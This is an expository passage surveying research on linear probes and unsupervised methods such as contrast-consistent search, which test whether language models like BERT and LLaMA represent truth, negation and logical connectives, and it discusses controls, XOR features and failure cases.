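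Given the facts of geography, the text of the sentence "Paris is not in France" is enough to determine that it is false. An untrained network's activations on the sentence also determine this. Almost any network's activations therefore contain the truth value, so finding it there shows nothing about pretraining. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most powerful probe available. They regard the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" as a false dichotomy.

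The best reply is that discovery concerns how easily the structure can be extracted. A probe that recovered truth from a text file would itself have to supply the knowledge of geography and the meaning of "not". Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a meaningful question and urge others to define it precisely.

Their results show why this is needed. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, in eleven languages. BERT seemed to carry more information about parts of speech in only five. In the other six it seemed to carry the same amount or slightly less, which their theorem rules out. So even their most powerful probes were partly measuring how hard the information was to extract.

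Description length is one measure of ease, because it counts both the probe's errors and the effort of building it. Linear readability is another, because the main steps in each layer begin by multiplying the activations by weights, which lets later layers easily pick up anything a linear probe can read. We should therefore conclude that pretraining put truth into a form that a simple function can learn to extract from few examples, which neither the raw text nor an untrained network offers.

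### Surface features

The word "not" is an obvious shortcut for a probe meant to detect whether a statement is true. Researchers can remove it by including equal numbers of true and false statements, both among those with "not" and among those without it. They can also balance content words by pairing each city with its own country as often as with a wrong one, and by using each country equally often in true and false statements, so that no single word predicts the answer.

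Inference problems contain more shortcuts. Ryb, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *AnaLog*, built 24,000 problems that control for several of them. The task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis. For example, "Jennifer is in front of Elizabeth and Jennifer is to the north of Linda" entails "Jennifer is in front of Elizabeth" but not "Elizabeth is to the north of Linda". Half of the hypotheses reuse the premise's words, and exactly 50% of the hypotheses in each half follow from the premise, so word overlap doesn't help predict the answer. Models often treat negation as a sign that a hypothesis doesn't follow, so Ryb and colleagues used it only in premises that needed it.

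Researchers froze four language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and fitted a linear probe to the last layer. A second probe, given the same problems with the words in scrambled order, reached about 60% accuracy, so the words alone carried some information about the answer. Accuracy on the intact problems was about 20 points higher, averaged across the models. Random vectors gave chance accuracy.

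Some of those 20 points may come from grammar. One in eight of the hypotheses is a deliberate jumble of words, and none of these follow from the premise. A probe that detected only the jumbles and answered "entailed" to everything else would score 62.5%. The scrambled baseline can't account for this because it scrambles every sentence. Ryb and colleagues compared BERT's results on different kinds of problems and concluded that it went beyond such heuristics, though it remained sensitive to the problems' wording.

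More recent work compares probes with simpler methods of classifying the text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires a probe to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) shows why such a requirement matters. It probes Llama-3-8B for concepts such as ambition, and for passages of a few sentences, the average of the model's input word vectors was enough to detect them. Detection required the model's own computation only for longer passages.

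### The exclusive-or argument

Even when no single word reveals the answer, a combination of simple features might. For negated statements, there is a mathematical argument that a linear probe can't combine these features. Let c be 1 if the statement without "not" is true, and let n be 1 if the sentence contains "not".

| Statement | c | n | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | yes |
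| Paris is in Spain | 0 | 0 | no |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | no |
| Paris is not in Spain | 0 | 1 | yes |

The statement is true when exactly one of c and n is 1, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). If the activations contain only c and n, along two separate directions, a linear probe can't compute XOR, because adding "not" changes the probe's score by the same amount whether c is 1 or 0. The probe gets at most three of the four statements right, or 75%.

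A linear probe can compute XOR if the network also computes a third feature, cn, which is 1 only when c and n are both 1. XOR then equals c + n − 2cn, which is linear in the three features. A linear probe that gets all four kinds of statement right therefore seems to show that the network combined "not" with the fact. Linear probes on several models do get all four right, at least for simple statements about cities.

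Marks found a serious problem with this inference. He put "Alice:" in front of half of his statements about cities and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then probed LLaMA-2-13B for the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not". The probe was almost perfectly accurate, although the model has no obvious reason to compute this XOR and Marks had expected the probe to fail. His probes for other pointless combinations were also almost perfectly accurate.

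If a model makes the XOR of any two features linearly readable, a linear probe can compute every logical function of them. For example, "both" is (a + b − XOR)/2 and "at least one" is (a + b + XOR)/2. The probe's simplicity then doesn't rule out that the probe is doing the logic itself. A successful truth probe might show only that the model represents "not", represents which cities are in which countries, and mixes features indiscriminately.

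The mixing did depend on training, since the Alice-and-"not" probe reached no more than 75% accuracy in the model with shuffled weights. But in a toy experiment by a commenter on the post, XORs became readable in random networks when the input contained many copies of each feature, so the shuffled-weights control needs to be repeated for each architecture.

Readable XORs of arbitrary features also don't seem to be universal. Another commenter tried to replicate the result with a different model and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Each feature could be read with over 90% accuracy, but their XOR with only 75%, though the commenter had low confidence in this. A third reported that in Pythia-70m, a very small model, XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer at a single point in training.

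A more useful reply is that the pointless XORs are only weakly represented. In LLaMA-2-13B, the activations varied most along the direction for "not", and the direction for "Alice" came third. The XOR of the two began to appear only around sixth place. The strength of an XOR affects how well probes transfer. Suppose truth shifts the activations by an amount s in one direction, and the XOR of truth and "Alice" shifts them by r in another. If every training statement starts with "Alice:", the two features are indistinguishable. A probe that points from the average false statement to the average true one will use both, and its scores will be proportional to s² + r². On statements that start with "Bob:", the XOR part reverses and the scores shrink to s² − r². If s = r, the probe does no better than guessing. If s is twice r, the scores fall by only 40%.

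Marks found that truth probes transferred well from "Alice" to "Bob", which suggests that r was small there. They transferred less well from affirmative statements to negated ones. The interfering feature there is the XOR of truth and "not", which equals c, the truth of the statement without "not". It makes sense that a model would represent c strongly.

Pointless XORs could also serve as a control task. A researcher could fit one probe to the truth of possibly negated statements and another to the XOR of c and "starts with Alice". Both probes might be almost perfectly accurate, so description length would be a better comparison. If the truth labels took far fewer bits to encode, that would suggest the model represents negation differently from an arbitrary pairing. If both sets of labels took the same number of bits, the truth probe would be weak evidence of logical structure.

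According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a probe's score shows whether a concept is encoded but not how. To find out whether the model uses an encoded truth value, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

### When a probe fails

Pirozelli and colleagues fitted probes to the frozen RoBERTa-large on four sets of logic problems, with these results:

| Dataset | Average words per problem | Always guessing the commonest label | Best probe |
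|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 64 | 35.3% | 32.9% |
| LogicNLI | 212 | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| RuleTaker | 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| SimpleLogic | 467 | 50.0% | 61.2% |

They conclude that the pretrained model appears to have no proper logical reasoning skills. The information objection applies here in reverse. The text of each problem determines its answer, so in principle the activations should determine it too. The failure shows that these probes couldn't extract the answer from the activations they were applied to.

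The probe used only the last layer's vector for a special token at the start of the text. RoBERTa is pretrained to fill in hidden words, which does little to make it collect the answer to a logic problem in that vector. Problem length may also matter, since LUKE, a model based on RoBERTa's architecture, beat the baseline on AnaLog's much shorter problems, where the probe also used a single special token. The one positive result in the table, 61% on SimpleLogic, is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of rules predicts the answer in problems of this kind, and a probe might reach 61% from that alone.

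A probe can also fail for lack of data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* contrasts control tasks, which test whether a positive result is trustworthy, with a detectability threshold, which determines when a negative result is informative. For a simplified calculation, assume that a truth direction would give 84% accuracy if known exactly, and that each of the 4,096 activation values has equal random noise. A probe based on the difference between the average true and average false statement would score about 59% when fitted to 200 statements and about 76% when fitted to 4,000. The representation is the same in both cases, but 59% looks almost like a failure. FOLIO has only 1,003 training problems and 204 test problems, so the 32.9% score on it is not reliably different from guessing.

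A linear probe may also miss a property that the model stores nonlinearly, as in an XOR pattern. Pirozelli and colleagues partly addressed this by trying a three-layer probe, which gave similar results. They also had a good positive control. After they fine-tuned the model on RuleTaker and froze it, a new probe reached 99.4%, so the method can find the answer when it is accessible.

A negative result is strongest when the researcher has tried every layer and several token positions, has enough data to detect a weak signal, and can read some other property, such as the presence of "not", from the same activations. Such a result supports the claim that the answer isn't easily readable from any single activation. A model that writes out its steps may still reason well, because it can reach the answer over many tokens without representing it when the question ends.

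## Probes that are themselves trained on logical constraints

Most of the probes so far learned from labelled statements. Labels are a problem when nobody knows the right answer or when people's answers may be wrong. A logical constraint can replace them, because a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. The researcher freezes the model and adjusts the probe until its outputs satisfy the constraint. The loss resembles those used to train a network to obey logic, but its gradient changes only the probe's parameters, w and b. If the fitted probe obeys the constraint, the logic may come from the model's activations or from the fitting.

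### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It has five steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the frozen model and keep the activation at the last token of each. Call these x⁺ for "yes" and x⁻ for "no".
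3. Subtract the average "yes" activation from every x⁺, and the average "no" activation from every x⁻. Without this normalisation, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the final word.
4. Fit a linear probe p = σ(w·x + b). With p⁺ and p⁻ as its outputs for the two halves of a pair, minimise the average of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
5. To answer a question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and compare the result with 0.5.

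The first part of the loss, the consistency term, is the negation constraint. For the Paris example, with 0.9 and 0.4, it is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would bring this term to zero, so the second part, the confidence term, penalises the smaller of the two probabilities. For Paris it is 0.4² = 0.16, so the total is 0.25, the same as for 0.5 and 0.5. The total falls to 0.06 at 0.75 and 0.25 and reaches zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. Like semantic loss, the CCS loss penalises uncertainty even when the probabilities are coherent, so a CCS output of 0.95 doesn't mean the model is 95% sure.

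The loss also doesn't determine which output means "yes", because swapping 1 and 0 leaves it at zero. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and reported the more accurate one, so guessing would score slightly above 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, common sense and other subjects. With one model excluded because it had already been trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. CCS probes fitted only to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, so what the probes detected was not specific to reviews.

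CCS could also be right when the model's answers were wrong. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers in front of the questions, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may not have been imitating the falsehoods, though, because correct answers in the same position had a similar effect.

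Burns and colleagues explain these results by noting that a representation of truth must be consistent across negations, and they expect few other features in a language model to have this property. If so, a probe that achieves a low loss has probably found a representation of truth.

### Why any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if a question has it and 0 if not. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

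- Consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0.
- Confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The probe's answer to each question is the average of h and h, which is h. It answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters and has a perfect loss. (The outputs of σ only approach 0 and 1, so in practice the loss approaches zero without reaching it.)

Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. It uses a symmetric confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², because the original term favours low probabilities. For any probe and any list of desired answers, another probe gives all those answers with exactly the same loss. It replaces both outputs p with 1 − p on each question where the first probe disagrees with the list. For Paris, outputs of 0.9 and 0.4 become 0.1 and 0.6. The consistency term stays at 0.09 and the symmetric confidence term at 0.01,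 but the average that decides the answer moves from 0.75 to 0.25.

The loss can't distinguish truth from some other features because it requires only that a feature switch between the two halves of every pair. "Is Paris in France? Yes" is true because the final word matches the correct answer to the question, and changing the final word makes the text false. The final word can also be compared with some other feature of the question, such as whether its number of letters is even, and that match switches between the two halves as well.

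The theorems show that such probes exist, but fitting might not find them, and a linear probe might not be able to express them. A linear probe can easily express them on the training questions, because its thousands of adjustable numbers let it match nearly any feature of a few hundred questions. On new questions, it can succeed only if it can read the combination of feature and final word from the activations. Which feature CCS finds therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the fitting procedure. Farquhar and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect it to be truth.

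### Banana, shed and Alice

To see which features CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added a distracting word to texts containing film reviews. Each review appeared in two texts that asked for its sentiment, one labelled "positive" and the other "negative". After the label in both texts, they added "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They then fitted CCS 50 times, with different random starting values, to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

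The probes predicted sentiment well on the original text. Adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead separated texts containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

This is surprising at first because both texts in a pair end with the same word, and a feature that doesn't change within a pair can't satisfy the consistency term. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on the exclusive-or (XOR) features that Marks found in LLaMA-2-13B. Suppose the model represents the XOR of "the label is positive" and "the last word is Shed".

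| Last word | XOR with the label "positive" | XOR with the label "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

The XOR switches value within every pair, in opposite directions for the two words. It averages 0.5 over both the "positive" and the "negative" texts, so subtracting each group's average doesn't remove it. A probe that reads the XOR satisfies both terms of the loss and classifies reviews by their last word.

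Laurito and colleagues fix this by normalising the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews separately. Among the "Banana" reviews, the XOR is 1 for every "positive" text and 0 for every "negative" one, so subtracting the average of each set of texts removes it. The researcher doesn't need to know about the words in advance, because an algorithm finds the groups by averaging the two activations in each pair and clustering pairs with similar averages. One text in each pair is true and the other is false, so truth mostly cancels out in the average and the clusters form around other features. With random words added to the reviews, this cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%.

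A second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed a similar pattern, but only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

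Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have been detecting whether the label matched the word after "Alice thinks it is", rather than tracking an opinion. Because real datasets are unlikely to state an opinion so plainly, they also ran an experiment in which the prompt didn't give Alice's answer to the question being tested. The prompt contained examples of her classifying texts by topic and an explanation that she always gives the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while still doing well on other topics. However, Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result on three other models, where CCS remained accurate.

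Cluster normalisation therefore helps against distractions like "Banana". Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't solve the problem of distinguishing a model's own knowledge from knowledge the model simulates, such as a character's.

### How much the consistency term contributes

When CCS predicts the right answers, the logic in its loss may not be the reason. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences x⁺ − x⁻ and classified each question by whether its projection onto that direction was positive or negative. This method's accuracy averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also tended to give the same answers, and concluded that the consistency condition has little effect.

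Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this by removing each term of the loss in turn. They used Llama-2-7B and datasets on which CCS works well.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities and countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
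| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The negation constraint does poorly alone because a probe can satisfy it trivially. If the activations hardly vary along w, the probe's totals might be 0.01 and −0.01, which give probabilities of 0.5025 and 0.4975. These sum to exactly 1 but contain almost no information. The confidence term favors directions with large variation, which in contrast pairs often include the direction that separates right from wrong answers.

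Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should be judged relative to this variation. In one version of their method, the researcher looks for the w of length 1 that minimises

Σ (w·x⁺)(w·x⁻)

A pair with values 2 and −2 contributes −4, one with 0.01 and −0.01 contributes almost nothing, and one with 2 and 2 contributes +4. So the best direction gives large and opposite values to the two halves of each pair. This direction is an eigenvector of a matrix, so it can be computed exactly with standard linear algebra and doesn't depend on random starting values. On the datasets where CCS is reliable, this method is about as accurate.

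The formula also helps explain why PCA does so well. As Laurito and colleagues show, the variation of the differences has two parts:

Σ (w·x⁺ − w·x⁻)² = Σ [(w·x⁺)² + (w·x⁻)²] − 2 Σ (w·x⁺)(w·x⁻)

The first part rewards large values and the second rewards opposite ones, so PCA on differences takes some account of the negation structure. But it gives more weight to overall variation than Schouten and Bloem's method does, and this sometimes makes it find the wrong direction. When Schouten and Bloem used the activation at the full stop instead of the answer word, PCA's accuracy was 51% on cities, 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on comparisons, while CCS scored between 92% and 98%. The negation structure can therefore help by excluding directions that vary a lot but don't switch within pairs, though it doesn't help choose between truth and other features that do switch.

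Such features also occur in ordinary data. On COPA, a dataset of two-choice questions about everyday causes and effects, CCS was barely better than guessing on average. Schouten and Bloem looked at the texts with the most extreme values along their top direction and found that it tracked sentiment, because one answer often described something pleasant and the other something unpleasant. The second-best direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

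Each direction has a score for how strongly it contrasts the pairs, and two high scores are a sign that the data contains more than one contrasting feature. A single high score wouldn't establish that the direction is truth, since "Banana" and "Shed" could produce one too. When there are two, the scores don't show which direction is truth. Identifying the second direction as the better candidate in COPA required the correct answers, which CCS was meant not to need.

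The origin of the logic doesn't matter for some purposes. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) uses the fact that two classes exclude each other as prior knowledge to improve classification. The method succeeds if it classifies well, whatever it reads from the activations. By contrast, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still interprets a CCS output as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. Its loss has the same two terms, so that interpretation needs other evidence.

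### Logic Tensor Probes

CCS uses a single logical rule. In *Probing LLMs for logical reasoning*, Manigrasso, Schouten and colleagues (2024) built the Logic Tensor Probe, which is based on the Real Logic of Logic Tensor Networks and can evaluate many kinds of formula. An attention layer learns which tokens to read for the subject, action and object of a sentence. Small neural networks turn its output into truth values for predicates, such as "the object is the class German Shepherd". Real Logic combines these values into a truth value for the whole formula. Fitting the probe changes the attention layer and the small networks, while the language model stays frozen.

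The probe was applied to BERT-large and an instruction-tuned version of OpenLLaMA-7B. The first dataset had 6,014 training statements about animals. Half were true, such as "Gordon is a German Shepherd" and "German Shepherd is a Carnivore", and half had the subject and object reversed, as in "German Shepherd is a Gordon". Each training formula contained one predicate. Conjunctions such as "Kobe is a cheetah and Kobe is a carnivore" appeared only in the test. The score is an average truth value, with a maximum of 1. One baseline used shuffled labels, and the other replaced OpenLLaMA's activations with random numbers.

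OpenLLaMA's conjunctions scored 0.73 to 0.74, and both baselines scored 0.00. Because the fitting never enforced the conjunctions, Manigrasso and colleagues attribute the high scores to logical consistency in the probe's predictions and, by extension, in the model's representations.

The inference is weak because the probe computes the "and" itself. It reads the predicates from the activations and combines their values with a formula. Manigrasso and colleagues give their formulas for "not", "if" and "for all", but not for "and". Real Logic usually uses multiplication, and taking the lowest value is a common alternative. The table shows the results of applying both formulas to the average scores of the separate predicates.

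| Conjunction | Model | Product of the parts | Lowest part | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, action, class | OpenLLaMA | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus name and diet group | OpenLLaMA | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus name and habitat | OpenLLaMA | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Name, action, class | BERT | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus name and diet group | BERT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
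| The same, plus name and habitat | BERT | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

For OpenLLaMA in the first row, the parts score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.79, and their product is about 0.77. This won't necessarily match the reported score exactly, because the product of averages differs from the average of products. The conjunctions also include checks on which word is the subject and which is the object, and these have no separate scores. Still, how well the probe reads the parts roughly explains the reported scores, without assuming that the model itself represents the conjunction. The baselines score 0.00 for a similar reason: neither could identify the animals' names, and one value near zero brings the whole conjunction down to zero.

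The test sentences also state the conclusion. The probe can find "carnivore" in the activations for "Kobe is a cheetah and Kobe is a carnivore" just by detecting a word in the sentence. A better test would give the model "Kobe is a cheetah" alone and check whether "carnivore" can be read from the activations. It should also use species that were not in the probe's training data, because otherwise the probe itself could have learned that cheetahs are carnivores.

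The second dataset tested implications using FrameNet, a database of sentences labelled with the kinds of situation they describe, called frames. Some frames imply others, as a hostile encounter implies emotions. The probe trained on OpenLLaMA's activations scored 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the probe with shuffled labels and 0.94 for the one with random features. Using the activations therefore improved the score by only 0.02 over random features.

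The baselines are this high because of the formula for implication, 1 − a + ab. If the probe gives 0.5 to both frames, the score is 0.75. If it gives the first frame 0.1 and the second 0.4, the score is 0.94. Any one frame is absent from most sentences, so a probe can score high by giving low values to the "if" part. This is the vacuous satisfaction that He and colleagues found with blue objects. Reporting the score only for sentences where the probe predicts the first frame avoids the problem.

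The labels are another problem, because Manigrasso and colleagues used FrameNet's relations to label each sentence with its implied frames. The loss did not include the implications, but the labels already obeyed them, so a probe could satisfy the implications just by matching the labels it was fitted to.

Manigrasso and colleagues note that a model may recall a stored association instead of deducing it, and they don't claim that a successful probe always proves reasoning. They also report a result that counts against deduction. If a model inferred an implied frame from a stated one, the implied frame should become readable in a later layer. But in both models, the two kinds of frame were most readable in the same layers, and they conclude that the models probably reach both at once. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a property may be easiest to read some layers after the model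 computed it.

### Held-out constraints

Satisfying a logical constraint can be evidence about the model's logic only if the constraint was not used to fit the probe. On its training statements, a probe with enough parameters can satisfy negation whatever the model represents. On new statements, it has to find a feature that differs between a statement and its negation, but a feature unrelated to truth, such as one based on the words "Banana" and "Shed", is enough.

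The Logic Tensor Probe shows that keeping a constraint out of the loss isn't sufficient. Three further conditions matter:

- The labels must not already encode the constraint, as they did for FrameNet's implications.
- The constraint must not follow from the probe's own formulas. If a probe computes "A and B" by multiplying a and b, the result always lies between a + b − 1 and the smaller of a and b. It satisfies the conjunction rule for any activations, including random ones.
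- The test must include cases that a vacuous answer would get wrong.

Suppose a researcher fits CCS to questions about cities and then tests it on conjunctions. Let A be "Paris is in France" and B be "Lyon is in Spain". The model processes "A", "B" and "A and B" as three separate texts, and the probe produces one value for each. The negation constraint does not restrict how these three values relate. The table shows invented results for five probes, all of which satisfy the negation constraint perfectly on single statements.

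| What the probe reads | A | B | A and B | Allowed range for "A and B" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | passes |
| Falsity | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 to 0.05 | fails |
| Whether the text ends in "Banana" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 to 0.05 | fails |
| The share of the parts that are true | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.05 | fails |
| The opinions of Alice, who believes both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.95 | passes |

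The researcher has to compare the pass rates of the CCS probe and the "Banana" probe over many conjunctions, because the "Banana" probe satisfies the rule about half the time if the extra words are random. Some of the conjunctions must have two true parts, because a probe that gives every conjunction a low value fails only on those.

The second row shows that conjunction can also identify which end of the direction means "true". The negation constraint still holds if the two ends are swapped, but a conjunction of a true and a false statement must be false. Burns and colleagues proposed using this to identify the true end without labels, though in their own evaluation they chose whichever end gave higher accuracy.

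A probe that tracks Alice's opinions passes because her opinions are coherent. Burns has suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. They expect more consistency conditions to remove distractions such as "Banana" but not these simulated beliefs. Passing on conjunction would therefore be evidence that the model represents something with logical structure. Researchers would still need questions on which Alice is known to be wrong to tell whether the probe tracks truth or her opinion.

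## Truth representations tested on "not", "and" and "or"

A probe fitted to simple statements with known labels tests logic more cleanly than one fitted to a logical constraint, because the fitting doesn't determine how the probe treats "not", "and" or "or". The researcher fits the probe to sentences such as "Paris is in France" and then applies it, unchanged, to "Paris is not in France". If the frozen model's representation of truth respects negation, the probe's output should change from true to false.

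In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran an early test of this kind on LLaMA-30B. They trained small neural networks as probes on true and false statements about several topics, then tested them on a topic left out of training. The table gives the probes' accuracy on scientific facts at three of the model's 60 layers.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
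|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated, after fitting to affirmative statements only | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated, after adding negations from another topic | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

Roughly half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would score about 18%, because it would be wrong about the negation of every fact it had right. The actual scores of 37% to 41% show that "not" changed the readings, but much less reliably than logic requires.

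The probes in the last row had an easier task because their training data included the affirmative version of every test statement, as well as 550 negated statements about companies. They still did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably detected a property that correlates with truth in simple sentences, such as being true and containing no negation.

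### Truth and polarity

Marks and Tegmark found a pattern that helps explain the failure. In LLaMA-2-13B, they compared the direction that separates true from false statements about cities with the direction that separates true from false negated versions of those statements. The two directions are opposite in early layers, perpendicular somewhat later, and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features are involved, truth and close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". Closely associated terms appear together in true affirmative statements and in false negated ones.

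Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put a similar idea into a formula. They approximate a statement's activation as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity. The truth value τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one.

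| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The product τp is the same with and without "not", so t_P reflects only whether Paris and the country belong together, which is the feature c from the exclusive-or argument. Adding "not" reverses the value along t_G, so only t_G bears on whether the model has combined "not" with the fact.

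For affirmative statements, true and false differ along t_G + t_P, and this is the direction that a probe fitted to them will find. For negated statements they differ along t_G − t_P. How well the probe transfers depends on the product of the two:

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still ranks true negations above false ones, though by a smaller margin. If the lengths are equal, it can't separate them, and if t_P is longer, the ranking reverses. The table uses invented lengths, with t_G and t_P at right angles.

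| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Angle between the affirmative and negated directions | True minus false, affirmative | True minus false, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 143° | 20 | −16 |
| 2 | 2 | 90° | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 37° | 20 | 16 |

The rows, from top to bottom, resemble the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw from early to late layers. On this account, association dominates at first and truth dominates later.

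Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct using five of six topics and tested them on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both polarities. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts. Five other models gave similar results. One was the base version of LLaMA-3-8B, which suggests that the structure comes from pretraining rather than instruction tuning.

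The two directions account for more than 60% of the variation between the average true and average false statements of different topics, but only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it didn't transfer to other topics. When they added conjunctions to its training data, it did transfer to conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics. Compound statements may therefore involve further structure, and Bürger and colleagues claim only that the representation of truth has at least two dimensions.

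They also built a classifier that uses t_G and adjusts its threshold using a separate direction for the presence of "not". It reached 93.9% accuracy on new topics, while an ordinary linear probe fitted to the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements reached 94.6%. The geometry explains why probes fitted only to affirmative statements fail, but it isn't needed for high accuracy once the training data includes negations.

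### Eight models and four kinds of probe

Bao and colleagues tested how far transfer across "not" depends on the model. They used the same six topics: animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish translations. For each topic they fitted probes to the affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions of the same statements, so the test required no new facts. There were four kinds of probe:

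- logistic regression, the standard linear probe
- a linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between true and false statements
- the mass-mean probe, which points from the average false statement to the average true one
- a neural network with three hidden layers

They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC on the negated statements exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
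|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, a simple linear probe did about as well as the neural network, so the truth direction didn't depend on a powerful probe.

Bao and colleagues tested whether the probes could create such a direction themselves by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitting the probes to 70% of the animal statements. On the remaining 30%, the AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression and the support vector machine, 0.52 for the neural network and 0.58 for the mass-mean probe. Guessing could produce an AUROC of 0.58 because the test set had only about 50 statements. With the pretrained weights, all four probes had an AUROC of 1.0.

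This is good evidence that the separation of true from false animal statements comes from training. However, the control covers only one topic and one model, and it includes no negations, so it doesn't test whether consistency under negation also comes from training. Still, a network that can't separate the affirmative statements has no truth values for negation to reverse.

### Is the probe or the model at fault?

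Bao and colleagues use these results to dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation that the probes had learned something other than truth. They attribute the inconsistency to the model instead, because the same probes fail on weak models and succeed on strong ones.

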